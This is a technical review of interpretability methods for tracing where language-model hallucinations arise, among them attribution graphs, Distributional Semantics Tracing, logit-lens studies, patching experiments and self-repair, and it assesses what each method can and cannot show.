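A feature becomes active when the sum of the edges into it exceeds its threshold. In an invented example for the bass prompt, a "musical event" feature at "concert" has a strength of 2 and a weight of 0.6 to an "instrument" feature at "bass", which gives an edge of 1.2. A "fish" feature with a strength of 3 and a weight of −0.3 gives an edge of −0.9, and an error node adds 0.5. The total is 0.8, so the "instrument" feature becomes active if its threshold is 0.5. Without the error node, the total would be 0.3 and the feature would stay inactive. The graph can't show where the error node's contribution comes from, because error nodes have no incoming edges.

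Each edge is a direct effect. It includes information that attention carries from one position to another, but not effects that pass through a third feature, which appear as paths of several edges.

Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node to add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these scaled edges, A² contains the influence along paths of two edges, A³ along paths of three, and so on. The total influence is

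B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. By default they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which usually removes nine nodes in ten. For one prompt about an acronym this left 55 nodes, compared with 236 at a setting of 95%. The absolute values have a drawback, since two paths that cancel each other out both count as influential although together they change nothing.

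Researchers then name the features and group similar ones by hand. *Circuit Tracing* includes a graph for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which the 18-layer model completes with "basketball" at 65% confidence. One path starts at "plays" and "sport" and makes sports in general more likely as answers, while another starts at the name and makes basketball more likely. Suppressing either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group affected the answer strongly and the other group much less, as expected if the two paths are parallel.

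### Testing the graph

Such experiments matter because the graph describes the replacement model, which may work differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how later features changed in the original model. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

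That is a good result, but part of it comes from how the experiment works, as Ameisen and colleagues point out. These tests keep the attention weights fixed, and each edge was calculated from those same weights, so changing a feature is almost certain to change the features directly connected to it. Agreement between effects further along a path is more informative. When the researchers disturbed both models in the same way, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew over the following layers.

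Their tests of particular paths are also fairly coarse. They usually changed whole groups of features, often by reversing them instead of setting them to zero, and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. The tests are much stronger evidence for the general outline of a path than for the size of any one edge.

### Attention and inactive features

Fixed attention weights are a serious limitation for context errors, because the graph can show what information attention carried from a word but not why the model attended to that word. In the bass prompt, the model may go wrong because the question tokens attend to "bass" too early or give too little weight to "concert", and the graph would not explain either. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts where this limitation made their graphs essentially useless. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War,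 the graph showed that the model answered "B" because it had attended to "B", but not how it recognised 1945 as the right year.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to cover this choice. An attention head calculates its score for two positions by multiplying their vectors, with a learned matrix in between. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, so a researcher can list the pairs that contributed most. The team applied this to a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends at "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". Part of the score came from a feature at "Sally" for the names of aunts and uncles. When the team removed that feature from the attention calculation in selected heads, the model predicted common names for aunts instead.

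The extension has its own drawbacks. Kamath and colleagues switched from transcoders to sparse autoencoders, so the edges that pass through MLP blocks are no longer exact sums. A head's final weights also depend on how each position's score compares with all the others, and finding which other positions matter most still takes manual work. Tassis and Crovella (2026) avoid transcoders with a method that finds, in a single run, the signals that cause a head to attend from one token to another.

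Attribution graphs also normally leave out inactive features, which can matter for hallucination. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Anthropic group found that features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. If suppression of the "can't answer" features leads the model to invent an answer, a standard graph will not contain them. The group found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up "Michael Batkin" and focusing on features active in at least one of the two.

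### Graphs without a replacement model

Transcoders take a lot of computing time to train and are never perfect. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one for the nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 would take about 3,800 hours on an Nvidia H100, a processor for AI work. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead draws graphs from the model's own neurons, the individual entries of the long vector inside each MLP block. This requires no extra training and leaves no error nodes.

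Arora and colleagues score each neuron by multiplying its value by the rate at which the output changes with that value. To calculate the rate, they treat attention weights and some other quantities as constants, much as in the local replacement model. These graphs therefore also don't explain where the model attends. But they run their final tests on the unmodified model. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are". Arora and colleagues kept the highest-scoring neurons and set all the others to their average values. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved the model's preference almost completely, and removing those neurons instead eliminated nearly all of it.

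This partly contradicts *Circuit Tracing*, where neurons did clearly worse than transcoders. Arora and colleagues object that the earlier comparison only filtered out weakly active neurons and never tested neurons with a good scoring method. Their evidence on sparsity comes mostly from verb agreement, a much simpler task than recalling an obscure fact, so it's unclear which approach would work better on hallucinations.

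They also traced the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The method selected 257 neurons. They picked 23 of these by hand and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's strength altered the model's top answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named a capital, but of a different state. A causal map should predict this kind of result correctly, since no one had used that change to draw the graph. But they chose the strength of each change from a wide range, which gave each group several chances to produce the expected result.

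Researchers use their own judgement to select and name the nodes in most of these graphs. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies attribution graphs to a model that also processes images, experts derive the final circuit by hand. *ADAG* (2026), from the group behind the neuron method, automates both the grouping and the description of nodes.

### Distributional Semantics Tracing in 2025

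The first version of DST combined several existing tools. Bhatia and colleagues used causal path tracing to identify the components that mattered most for the output, and derived the important concepts from those components. They then used Patchscopes to measure how the meaning of the hidden states drifted at the key layers, and subsequence tracing to link those states to the words in the prompt that triggered the error. Finally, they assembled the findings into a network for each layer, with concepts as nodes.

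One of their examples was a prompt about seeing a trunk in a forest. In the network for a wrong answer, the link from "trunk" to "car" was stronger than the link from "trunk" in a forest to "tree". They wrote the strength of a link from A to B as Ω(A ⇒ B) and said these strengths directly shape the final probabilities.

The description of the pipeline doesn't give a formula for Ω, and the tools measure different things. Patchscopes, for instance, inserts a hidden state into a second prompt, so by itself it can show what a vector contains but not how it affected the original answer. Without a rule for combining the signals, it is hard to say what would have to happen in the model for a link's strength to be 0.6 rather than 0.3, or which experiment could prove the number wrong.

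### The 2026 procedure

In the revision of March 2026, Bhatia and colleagues replaced the pipeline with a much simpler procedure, which does have an exact formula. For one prompt and one layer, it works as follows:

1. Apply the unembedding to the hidden states at that layer, as the logit lens does, to score every token in the vocabulary.
2. Keep the K tokens with the highest scores. These are the concepts, and they become the nodes of the map.
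3. For each concept v, find the position in the prompt that most supports it at that layer. Call this position p(v).
4. Replace the token at p(v) with an unrelated one, run the model again, and compare the final probabilities of the other concepts.

The edge from concept v to concept w is the resulting drop in the probability of w:

edge(v → w) = P(w | prompt) − P(w | prompt with the token at p(v) replaced)

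An edge is positive if w was more likely with the original word in place, and negative if w was less likely.

Bhatia and colleagues illustrate the method with the two senses of "bank" in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. The example here uses an invented prompt and invented numbers. The prompt is "She stood by the river. The bank was full of", and the model's most likely next word is "money", although the context favours a riverbank. Suppose the concepts at some layer include "water", "mud" and "money". The position of "river" gives the most support to "water", and the position of "bank" gives the most support to "mud" and "money".

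| Prompt | P(water) | P(mud) | P(money) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| "river" replaced with "door" | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| "bank" replaced with "garden" | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Subtracting each of the lower rows from the first gives the edges. The same formula gives the diagonal entries, which link each concept to itself.

| From | Replaced word | To water | To mud | To money |
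|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | river | +0.10 | +0.17 | −0.25 |
| mud | bank | +0.05 | +0.15 | +0.34 |
| money | bank | +0.05 | +0.15 | +0.34 |

The first row shows that "river" made "mud" more likely and "money" less likely, so the model used the context, but not enough to change the answer.

### What a DST edge measures

The last two rows must be identical because the starting concept v enters the calculation only through p(v), the word to replace. Two concepts with the same position produce the same altered prompt and therefore the same outgoing edges. A map of 20 concepts that draw on four positions contains only four different sets of outgoing edges. This is especially a problem for ambiguous words, because both senses are likely to have their strongest support at the ambiguous word itself. In the example, "mud" appears to support "money" strongly, although they belong to different senses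 of "bank". The edge only reflects that without the word "bank" there is little reason to mention money.

A concept can also come from a word other than the one at position p(v). By the middle layers, the vector at "bank" contains information from "river", and its support for "mud" may depend on that information, but DST would still replace "bank".

The interventions also add no evidence about how the map develops from layer to layer. The procedure uses a layer's hidden states to choose the concepts and their positions, but it then changes the prompt, not the layer itself, and measures the final output. If "money" and "water" are both on the list at layers 15 and 25, and p(money) is "bank" at both, the edge between them is the same at both layers. Any difference between the two maps comes from which concepts made the list and which positions they were assigned. The development across layers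 is therefore a logit-lens observation, with the weaknesses of that tool.

Two connected arrows do not necessarily form a chain of reasoning. The map has a positive edge from "water" to "mud" and another from "mud" to "money". Read as a chain, these would mean that the idea of water promotes the idea of money by way of mud. But the edge from "water" to "money" is −0.25, so replacing "river" made money more likely. The two positive edges come from separate experiments on different words, and neither experiment changed the concept "mud" inside the model. To test whether "mud" mediates an effect of "river", a researcher would have to replace "river", restore the hidden state that represents mud, and check whether the effect disappears. Meng and colleagues ran a test of this type when they held the MLP outputs fixed.

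A positive edge into w also can't be larger than the original probability of w, because no probability can fall below zero. Only words that the model might output next can therefore have strong positive incoming edges. The bass prompt calls for a yes or a no, so the probability that the next word is "guitar" is close to zero, and so is every positive edge into "guitar", however important the idea of a guitar may have been in the middle layers.

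A DST edge is the total effect of one prompt word on one possible output word, through all routes and layers, whereas an edge in an attribution graph is a direct effect between two internal features. Bhatia and colleagues make this distinction in the revision, where they call DST "not a mechanistic decomposition of the full forward pass", meaning the model's complete run from prompt to output. They also acknowledge that the method can miss evidence spread over several words. If the prompt mentioned both a river and a boat, replacing either one might change little because the other would still suggest a riverbank.

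DST produces a summary with little compute. It needs one extra run per concept, or fewer when concepts share a position. A full causal trace of a sixteen-token prompt in a 30-layer model takes 480 restored runs, and an attribution graph usually requires a trained transcoder. Replacing a word also gives the model ordinary tokens to process, whereas noise or a transplanted vector can put it into a state that no text would produce.

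For the bass prompt, DST could quickly show whether "concert" affects the probability of "Yes". If replacing the word changes nothing, the model may not be using that cue, although another word could be supplying the same evidence. If replacing it makes "Yes" more likely, the cue was making the error less likely, but something else outweighed it. Finding where in the network that happened would take activation patching or an attribution graph.

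## At which layer does the wrong answer take over?

Bhatia and colleagues use DST to locate an error in the layers as well as in the prompt. They divide a hallucination into three stages and mark the layer where each begins. The last of these layers is the commitment layer, which they described in 2025 as a point of no return. Other groups, using different methods, place the turning point anywhere from the first eighth of the layers to the last fifth. Much of this disagreement arises because the groups measured different events.

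### The three markers

In 2025, the markers came from a score called Distributional Semantics Strength (DSS). On the map for one layer, some paths fit the context, such as one from "bank" to "river" in a sentence about fishing, and others don't, such as one from "bank" to "money". If s is the strength of a path:

DSS = (sum of s over the paths that fit the context) / (sum of s over all active paths)

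A score near 1 means that the right reading dominates. Bhatia and colleagues introduced DSS for the last layer and then calculated it at every layer to find the markers:

- **Prediction onset** is where the score begins to fall because a wrong association has started to compete consistently.
- **Semantic inversion** is where the wrong paths become stronger than the right ones, which means that DSS drops below 0.5.
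- **The commitment layer** is where the right paths have collapsed and the wrong ones have stabilised.

Only the inversion point corresponds to a definite number. "Collapsed" and "stabilised" had no threshold, and the strengths themselves had no formula.

The 2026 revision replaces DSS with the Contextual Alignment Score (CAS), which anyone with access to the hidden states can calculate. With h(l) for the hidden state at layer l and v for the vector of a concept:

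CAS(l) = (sum of |cos(h(l), v)| over the concepts that fit the context) / (sum of |cos(h(l), v)| over all the concepts)

The cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The vertical bars remove any minus sign. Inversion now occurs at the layer where CAS falls below 0.8, and the commitment layer is the one from which CAS stays low until the end.

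The prompt "She stood by the river. The bank was full of" can serve as an example again, with invented cosines for three concepts:

| Concept | Fits the context? | Cosine at layer 10 | Cosine at layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | yes | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| mud | yes | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| money | no | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| **CAS** | | 0.55 / 0.60 = 0.92 | 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75 |

By layer 20 the score is below 0.8, so the meaning counts as inverted. But the hidden state is still closer to "water" and to "mud" than to "money", and the two riverside concepts together hold three times as much of the score as "money" does. At the threshold they would hold four times as much. The 2025 definition required the wrong reading to overtake the right one, which fits the word "inversion" much better.

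The meaning of the threshold also depends on the list of concepts. If a hidden state were equally close to all three concepts in the table, CAS would be 0.67 because two of the three fit the context. If it were equally close to ten concepts, nine of which fit, CAS would be 0.9. CAS can therefore fall from one layer to the next because the list has changed, even if the state has not shifted toward the wrong reading.

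The absolute values cause a different problem. If the cosines for "water" and "mud" at layer 10 were −0.30 and −0.25, the state would point away from both, but CAS would still be 0.92. This may be rare, because DST fills its maps with the highest-scoring tokens at each layer, and these seldom have strongly negative cosines. Still, using the signed values would have avoided the problem.

Finally, the researcher has to decide which concepts fit the context before calculating the score. This is easy for "water" but harder for "people", who could be on a riverbank or in a branch of a bank. For a factual error, the researcher has to know the right answer, so CAS can describe a known error but can't detect a new one without that information.

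### Commitment at the last layer

Bhatia and colleagues' main example is an ambiguous "bank" in Qwen3-0.6B. They place the onset at layer 15, where "money" begins to compete with "river". In the 2025 version, they place commitment at layer 28. In the revision, they place inversion at layer 23 and commitment at layer 27.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 28 layers for this model, so commitment falls on the last layer if the count starts at zero, or on the one before it if the count starts at one. Almost nothing remains after that except the final rescaling and the unembedding, so the error is inevitable there only because the computation is nearly finished.

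This also weakens a suggestion from 2025 that the commitment layer would be a good place to correct the model. A correction needs later layers to act on it, unless the researcher changes the output directly. Inversion at layer 23 leaves more layers to do this, but showing that the inversion matters would require the same curve for prompts the model answers correctly. If CAS also drops around layer 23 on those prompts and then recovers, the drop is not a sign of hallucination.

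The early part of the curve is less reliable for Qwen3-0.6B because the model uses the same matrix to look up the starting vectors and to score the output tokens. In the first layers, the vector at each position is still mostly its own token's starting vector, so the logit lens may rank that token and similar ones highly whatever the context.

### When the model stops needing the context

Lepori and colleagues tested how long the model needs access to the cue, the sentence that fixes the meaning. They changed the flow of information between tokens and measured whether the answers changed, which makes their experiments the best independent evidence about a turning point.

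Besides the cue, each of their prompts has a subject whose meaning or properties depend on it, and the random Wikipedia sentences around the cue serve as distractors. One prompt sets the scene at a zoo, moves on to a sentence about college basketball, and ends "I see a seal. Is it an emblem?" Each of the three test sets uses a different kind of cue:

- **Ambiguous words.** There are 20 words with two cues each. With three random draws of distractors, this gives 120 pairs of questions for each number of distractors and position of the cue.
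- **Renamed capitals.** There are 741 pairs, and the cue also tells the model to forget its geography.
- **Professions.** The cue reveals a person's gender, for instance by saying that the soldier is somebody's grandmother. Forty professions give 240 pairs.

These sets were designed to put the model under strain, so we can infer little about ordinary use from the error rates. With five distractors, the model often did better if the cue came before them.

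In the internal analysis of Gemma 2, accuracy was 50% on the ambiguous words and 49% on the capitals, close to the intended 50%, but 85% on the professions. Blocking the distractors could therefore raise accuracy on the professions by at most 15 percentage points, so the other two sets are a better test of changes in both directions.

The attention that later tokens paid to the subject peaked in the middle layers on all three sets. The split that the logit lens showed at around layer 20, between runs that ended correctly and the others, was visible only as a difference between averages. For questions whose right answer is yes, Lepori and colleagues calculated

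difference(l) = mean gap in correct runs − mean gap in wrong runs

where the gap is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". They did the same for questions whose right answer is no.

They needed this comparison because Gemma 2 had a strong bias that changed with depth. The lens favoured "no" for nearly everything in the first half of the layers and "yes" in the second half. Between layers 20 and 30, "yes" was ahead even in runs that would end with "no", though by less than in runs that would end with "yes". A single run's final answer could be read directly only in the last several layers.

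This matters for prompts like the one about the bass, where the right answer is "No". In Gemma 2, a logit-lens trace of such a prompt would normally show the right answer leading in the early layers and the wrong one overtaking it halfway through the model, even if the model's final answer was correct. Someone who traced only the failures could easily mistake this general bias for the point where the error occurred.

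The blocking experiment avoids that mistake because it doesn't depend on the lens. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, as in Gemma 2, cutting off the cue or the distractors changed the answers only in roughly the first half of the layers. The effect ended near layer 10 in the smaller Gemma 2, which has 26 layers, and at about layer 20 in the larger one. Lepori and colleagues suggest that the point where the effect ends depends on the number of layers in the model, instead of coming after a fixed amount of processing. But two sizes of one model are weak evidence for a general rule, and layer 10 of 26 is somewhat before the middle.

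### The race between layers

Lepori and colleagues explain these results with the race-conditions hypothesis. They propose that the question tokens read from the subject within a certain range of layers, the critical window, and that errors happen because the subject's meaning is still unsettled in those layers.

To check the second part, they used Patchscopes to turn the subject's vector into a description. They inserted the vector into the prompt "Tell me about X X X" at the positions of the three Xs, let the model continue, and had another model judge which sense the description matched. For "bow" in a sentence about a ribbon, the descriptions from layers 0 and 6 described a bow and arrow, but by layer 8 they described a decorative knot. For "spring", the descriptions changed from a software framework at layer 0 to the season at layer 6 and a source of water at layer 8.

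With distractors in the prompt, the right sense tended to appear in later layers, as the hypothesis predicts. Among the failures, fewer subjects showed the right sense at any layer. Failures in which it never appeared don't fit the idea of a race so well, because a race assumes that the right sense forms but arrives too late. A simpler explanation may be that too little information from the cue reached the subject.

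The blocking experiment also doesn't establish when the window closes, because it cut off the cue, whereas the hypothesis is about reading from the subject. Once the vector for "seal" contains the information about the zoo, blocking the zoo has no effect, but the question tokens may still be reading from "seal". In the smaller Gemma 2, attention to the subject stayed high until about layer 18, well after the cue had stopped mattering, which gives some reason to think they are. But the question tokens might equally have taken the information directly from the cue. Lepori and colleagues have more direct evidence for the subject's role, since transplanting a better-resolved vector for it into an early layer often corrected the answer.

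Their hypothesis covers only errors in using context, and they explicitly exclude errors from missing knowledge. The hypothesis does not explain, for example, why a model gives a wrong date when nothing in the prompt could have corrected it.

### Collecting candidates and choosing between them

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) used mostly the tuned lens to study how four open models choose an answer after gathering what they need from the prompt. On multiple-choice questions, the valid options rose to the top of the ranking in the first half of the layers, but their order kept changing after that. In Pythia-6.9B, the leading letter switched repeatedly in the later layers, and on questions about whether a text was positive or negative, "positive" stayed ahead on average until the last layer.

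They supported this with activation patching. They took the hidden state at the answer position while the model was judging the sentiment of a text, and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a question with options A to D. When they did this in an early layer, the model still answered with one of the four letters. In a later layer, it answered "positive" or "negative", which didn't fit the question. From a certain depth onwards, the hidden state at the answer position therefore determines the kind of answer, and the rest of the prompt no longer corrects it.

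The experiment found a real turning point without relying on the lens. But at that point the model had only narrowed its output to a set of possible answers, and it selected one of them later. The tuned lens also predicted the depth of the change well in three of the models. It failed for Llama 3 8B, in which "neutral" ranked highly although it was not one of the options.

The same work shows why the top prediction at an early layer means little. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens, such as "the", in more than 75% of cases, compared with about a third at the last layer. Around 80% of these early predictions changed by the last layer. Gupta and colleagues interpret them as statistical guesses made before the model has used the context. The predictions may partly reflect the lens instead, because a lens trained to predict the final output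 does best by predicting common words when the hidden state contains little information about that output. Gupta and colleagues tested this by retraining the lens with the weight of "the" reduced a thousandfold. "The" was still the second most frequent prediction in early layers, so its training frequency alone can't explain the result.

With the logit lens, by contrast, the early layers seemed to favour mostly rare words, probably because the lens can't decode those layers properly. DST uses the logit lens to choose its concepts, so its maps of the first layers may contain many words unrelated to the model's processing.

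The layer at which an answer emerges also depends on the kind of word. Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B both have 32 layers. In both, when the final prediction was a word such as "the", it first reached the top of the ranking around layer 5. The first token of a multi-token factual answer did so around layer 25, and a single-token factual answer did so at layer 15 in Pythia and layer 20 in Llama. A takeover at layer 20 could therefore be early for one prompt and late for another, so a fair comparison needs answers of the same type.

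These figures are for correct answers. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the analysis for wrong answers, the first token of a multi-token answer no longer needed more layers than a single-token answer. They suggest that recalling a wrong fact takes less effort, but the right and wrong answers come from different questions, which may also differ in other ways.

*Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation* (2026) found a difference in the opposite direction for image captions. At each layer, the researchers measured the total probability of the small group of tokens that would have the highest probabilities at the final layer. This total rose earlier for truthful words than for hallucinated ones. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because hallucinated words may also be less certain at the final layer, and a lower final probability would usually mean lower probabilities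 at earlier layers.

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) question whether harder tasks use more layers. In their interventions, the depth of processing didn't vary with the complexity of the input, and the second half of the layers didn't build on intermediate results from the first. Gupta and colleagues instead measured when an answer becomes readable, which can happen later for a harder word even if the model does the same amount of processing. The finding about the second half of the layers fits the blocking experiment fairly well, since both suggest that models combine information mostly in the first half.

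Csordás and colleagues also fitted linear maps between models with different numbers of layers. Layers at the same relative depth corresponded best, as if the deeper model had spread the same calculation over more steps. This supports the suggestion that the critical window scales with the model, and is a good reason to report a turning point as a fraction of the depth as well as a layer number.

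### An early takeover in an audio model

*Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the earliest layer at which a wrong answer takes over. The study used Qwen3-Omni, a model that processes both sound and text through 48 layers. The researchers gave it each clip both as sound and as a caption the model had written, then selected 73 clips for which it answered correctly from the sound but wrongly from the caption. In one example, the model attributed a roar to a lion when it heard the clip and to a wolf when it read the caption.

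The researchers used the logit lens to find the depth at which the wrong concept first took over in the caption runs. The median was 12%, or about layer 6. The wrong concept took over in the first 35% of the layers in 46 of the 73 runs, and before the last layer in about 85% of runs. They conclude that the model usually settles on the wrong concept early and doesn't revise it.

This result depends on logit lens readings from early layers, which Fan and colleagues themselves describe as noisy. They limit their main claims to the middle layers, and the median falls well outside that range. They also selected runs in which the wrong concept had won. Testing whether an early lead makes an error likely would also require the runs in which a wrong concept led at 12% and then lost.

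Another difference is that the captions left out the detail that decided the answer, whereas the bass prompt contains the cue the model has to use. With the captions, the model had little evidence for the right answer, so the wrong concept may have taken over early because it had no strong competitor.

Fan and colleagues also ran two interventions on the same model. In one, they took ten clips for which the model answered correctly with the audio intact but wrongly with it blanked. They copied the hidden states at the audio positions from the intact run into the blanked run, one band of layers at a time. This restored the right answer in all ten cases for the first 35% of the layers, in nine for the layers between 35% and 80%, and in none for the last 20%.

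They interpret this as evidence that the model commits before the last fifth. The result shows that the audio positions no longer influence the answer at that depth, but the model may still be forming the answer at the position that produces it. In a clip about the assassination of John F. Kennedy, "assassination" was readable across much of the model's depth. "Dallas", the right answer to a question about the city, became the leading candidate at the answer position only in the last layers, after the model had finished using the audio.

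In the other intervention, they removed one layer at a time, passing its input straight to the next, and measured accuracy on 40 clips. Removing the first layer, where the sound enters, lowered accuracy by 65 percentage points. Removing any single interior layer lowered it by at most 10, and the average change in each of the three bands, excluding the first layer, was at most one point. When they examined the Kennedy clip more closely, removing the last layer prevented a valid answer, but no single removal stopped the right concept from appearing.

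If one interior layer decided the answer, removing it should have done far more damage, so a universal decision layer in this model is very unlikely. These layers may still be important, because neighbouring layers may do similar work and make up for a missing one. A particular hallucination might also depend on a particular layer, since the test measured general accuracy.

### Runs that diverge late

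Some hallucinations look the same as correct behaviour until near the end. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, gave ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. The right response to an unanswerable question is to say so, and any other answer counts as a hallucination. They measured the model's preference just before it produced its first token:

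margin = highest score of a token that begins an answer − highest score of a token that begins a refusal

A positive margin predicts that the model will answer, and the margin's sign matched the model's behavior in 97.6% of cases. Because the scores are sums over components, adding up the contributions layer by layer shows at which layer the margin becomes positive or negative.

The contributions favoured answering until about 80% of the depth in both refusals and hallucinations. Their total then fell sharply in the refusals. In the hallucinations, it kept rising until about 90% and then fell, but not enough to produce a refusal.

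Nguyen and colleagues also identified the components that mattered most for this choice. In the first 60% to 70% of the layers, more than twice as many of these components promoted answering as refusing, but the numbers were nearly equal once all layers were counted. This is good evidence for a gradual build-up with a late correction. However, the sums include only direct contributions, so a late component may be acting on a signal that an earlier layer calculated. The experiment also concerns the choice between answering and refusing, which may happen at a different depth from the choice between two wrong answers.

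The idea of a critical layer is older than DST. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models worked examples with either correct or false labels, followed by a new case to classify. In the early layers, accuracy measured with the logit lens was similar for both kinds of prompt. It then diverged between layers 13 and 14 of 28 in GPT-J, on all but two of the data sets, and between layers 13 and 17 in Llama 2 7B.

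Halawi and colleagues defined the critical layer as the one where the gap in accuracy between prompts with correct and false labels first reaches half its final size. Their accuracy curves diverged quite sharply, which is better evidence of a sharp transition than the existence of a critical layer, since a gap that grows slowly from zero also has one. But the wrong answer was far from settled at that depth. When they removed the layers after layer 16 of GPT-J, average accuracy with false labels rose from 37% to 48%, while accuracy with correct labels hardly changed. The late layers were therefore causing many of the errors, in this case by copying false labels from the prompt.

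### A range of layers and a gradual choice

The turning points differ so much partly because each method responds to a different event:

| Source | Model | Event | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-Omni | The wrong concept first takes over in a caption run | Median 12% |
| Lepori and colleagues | Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | Blocking the cue stops changing the answer | About half |
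| Halawi and colleagues | GPT-J | The effect of false labels reaches half its final size | About half |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Ten models | Refusals separate from hallucinated answers | About 80% |
| Bhatia and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B | The right reading's score stays low until the end | Last or next-to-last layer |

The blocking experiments give the strongest support for the idea that the model gathers its evidence within a range of layers, which ends near the middle for the tasks that Lepori and colleagues tested. The model then seems to choose its answer gradually. Leading candidates gain and lose support, and their order can change late, as it did in the multiple-choice questions and the refusals. A wrong reading of "bass" could therefore enter the answer position in the first half of the model without making "Yes" inevitable.

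A particular run could still have a sharp transition, because an average over hundreds of prompts would look gradual even if each run switched suddenly at its own layer. But DST's markers can't establish a sharp commitment, because they only show that a score stayed below a threshold in one undisturbed run. To show that the model could no longer have answered correctly, a researcher has to change the hidden state at or after the proposed commitment layer and see whether the right answer returns.

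## Can the model still recover after it has committed?

In 2025, Bhatia and colleagues wrote that the prediction becomes "effectively irreversible" at the commitment layer, but a score that stays low until the last layer can't show this. Suppose "Yes" pulls ahead of "No" at layer 20 of a 28-layer model and stays ahead. The last eight layers added nothing large enough to reverse the order, but they might have done so if their input had been different.

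Testing whether a commitment is irreversible requires an intervention, and anyone who claims it is irreversible has to specify which interventions count. If any intervention counts, the claim is false for every layer. For example, if a researcher replaces the final vector at the question mark with one from a run that answered "No", the model outputs "No", because it computes the answer from that vector alone. More useful questions are how small a change can still restore the right answer at a given layer, and whether the model ever makes such a change itself.

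An answer can also become fixed in two different ways. Within one run through the layers, it is fixed if the remaining layers no longer respond to the evidence against it. In the text, it is fixed once the model has written it. If the model has written "Yes", it computes every later word with "Yes" in its context, but it starts each word again from the first layer and could still write "Yes, although at a concert it would be an instrument". The commitment layer concerns a single run and the commitment step, the generated token at which the model chooses its answer, concerns the text, so we can infer little about one from evidence about the other.

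### Replacing the misread word

Lepori and colleagues tried to reverse errors within a single run by replacing the vector of the subject, the word whose meaning depends on the cue. They did this in three ways:

- **Cross-patching.** Gemma 2 made almost no errors when the prompt contained no distractors. The researchers took the subject's vector from the easy version of a prompt and inserted it at the same layer of the version with distractors. They tried every second layer in the first half of the model.
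- **Backpatching.** They took the subject's vector from a later layer and inserted it at an earlier layer of the same prompt. The correction therefore came from the model's own processing of the difficult version.
- **Frozen backpatching.** An inserted vector normally passes through the layers in between a second time, so it gets extra processing. To exclude this, they kept the vector fixed in all of those layers.

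All three raised accuracy on all three test sets, with similar results in Llama 2. Frozen backpatching worked about as well as ordinary backpatching, so most of the gain seems to come from making the right meaning available earlier. This is good evidence for the race-conditions hypothesis, because a vector that formed too late to help in its own layer did help when patched into an earlier one.

The size of the gain is harder to interpret. For each pair of questions, the researchers tried different combinations of layers and counted the pair as correct if any combination made the model answer both correctly. A search like this can succeed by luck. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, independent of the others, 200 attempts per pair would correct about 87% of the pairs.

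They therefore ran a baseline that only added random noise to the subject's vector, with about 200 attempts per pair. The noise helped very little. But it was small, with a standard deviation of 1% or 5% of the vector's values, and a vector from another layer may differ far more from the one it replaces. Inserting a late vector for an unrelated noun would have been a fairer comparison.

On the ambiguous words, searching over layers improved accuracy by more than 30 percentage points, but no single pair of layers did so when applied to every question. Many pairs gave modest gains, while moving late vectors into the earliest layers often lowered accuracy. Lepori and colleagues say the method isn't practical yet because the user would have to know in advance which word to patch and which layers to use.

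These experiments show that an error can be reversed if the correction reaches the subject within the critical window. Cross-patching stopped at the middle of the model, so it couldn't test the prediction that later corrections have no effect. In the audio experiment by Fan and colleagues, restoring the audio vectors no longer helped in the last fifth of the layers, which fits that prediction.

### Later layers can undo a change

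A failed correction doesn't prove that the answer was already settled, because later layers may have compensated for the intervention, an effect researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed attention layers one at a time while a model recalled facts, and found that another layer made up for part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect when they removed single attention heads from models of several families and sizes on ordinary text. The compensation was usually incomplete, varied a lot between prompts and sometimes exceeded the loss.

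When Rushing and Nanda removed an attention head, they traced part of the model's recovery to the final rescaling. If removing the head's output makes the vector shorter, the rescaling divides by a smaller number, so everything left in the vector has a larger effect on the output. Small groups of neurons in later layers accounted for another part of the recovery.

Suppose an attention head adds 2 points to the lead of "Yes" over "No". If a researcher removes the head and the later layers add 1.5 points more than before, the lead shrinks by only 0.5. The head then looks unimportant and the answer looks settled, but both impressions may be wrong. Calling this "repair" is also misleading, because the later layers move the output back toward the original whether the original was right or wrong.

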